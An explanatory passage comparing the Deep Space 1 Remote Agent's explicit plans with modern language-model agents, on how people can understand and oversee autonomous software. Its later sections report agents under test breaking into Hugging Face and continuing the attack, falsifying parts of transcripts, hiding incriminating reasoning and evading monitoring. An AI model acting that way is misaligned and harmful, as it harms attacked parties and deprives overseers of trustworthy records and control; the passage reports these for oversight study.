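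When a spacecraft follows a written sequence, people know what to expect from it. They lose this advantage when a program chooses its own actions, unless the program also produces a plan. Suppose a controller had no plan, only rules for starting and stopping the engine according to current conditions. If the engine kept running, people might not be able to tell even from a perfect log whether the program had stalled or was following its rules. With the Remote Agent's plan, people knew what to expect, as they would have with a written sequence.

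A plan can also record why an activity is there, which a list of commands usually does not. Bernard and colleagues explain that in conventional software, a programmer decides on a result and writes instructions to reach it, and the computer follows them with no representation of the result. A command sequence might contain a turn, an engine start and an engine stop, but only the people who wrote it would know that the turn was meant to point the spacecraft for the thrust. The Remote Agent's plan included this connection as a constraint that software could use.

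When an activity ran late, ExecView could work out which later ones would have to move. The executive could also try to restore a condition that an activity needed, such as a switch being on. In a conventional sequence, somebody would have to write that check separately.

The executive that made the plan useful was also the part that failed. A simpler program for running timed commands would have had fewer opportunities to deadlock, although Deep Space 1's conventional software had timing faults too. For two quiet days of thrusting and taking pictures, a timed command sequence with good logs could well have been the better choice. An explicit plan is more useful when the program has more to decide and people cannot write down its actions beforehand.

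### Agents built on learned models

Many newer AI agents use language models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI.

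The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. They learned much from these about why agents had joined the attack. But agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, and there was so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

An agent's written reasoning also may not be what drives its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitoring when testers instructed it to. Although these findings come largely from such tests, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

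Of the five kinds of help available in 1999, event records are the kind these agents provide most fully, as long as the agents cannot alter the records. The agents can also write plans, though they may not follow them. People can question the agents, but their answers may be as unreliable as their reasoning. METR could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Reading the source code or asking its programmers helps much less, because no programmer wrote the behaviour and there may be no faulty line to find. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

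People can still build an off switch, but waiting to use it may be more dangerous now. The Remote Agent sent no new commands from its plan while the team investigated, whereas the agents in July continued their attack.
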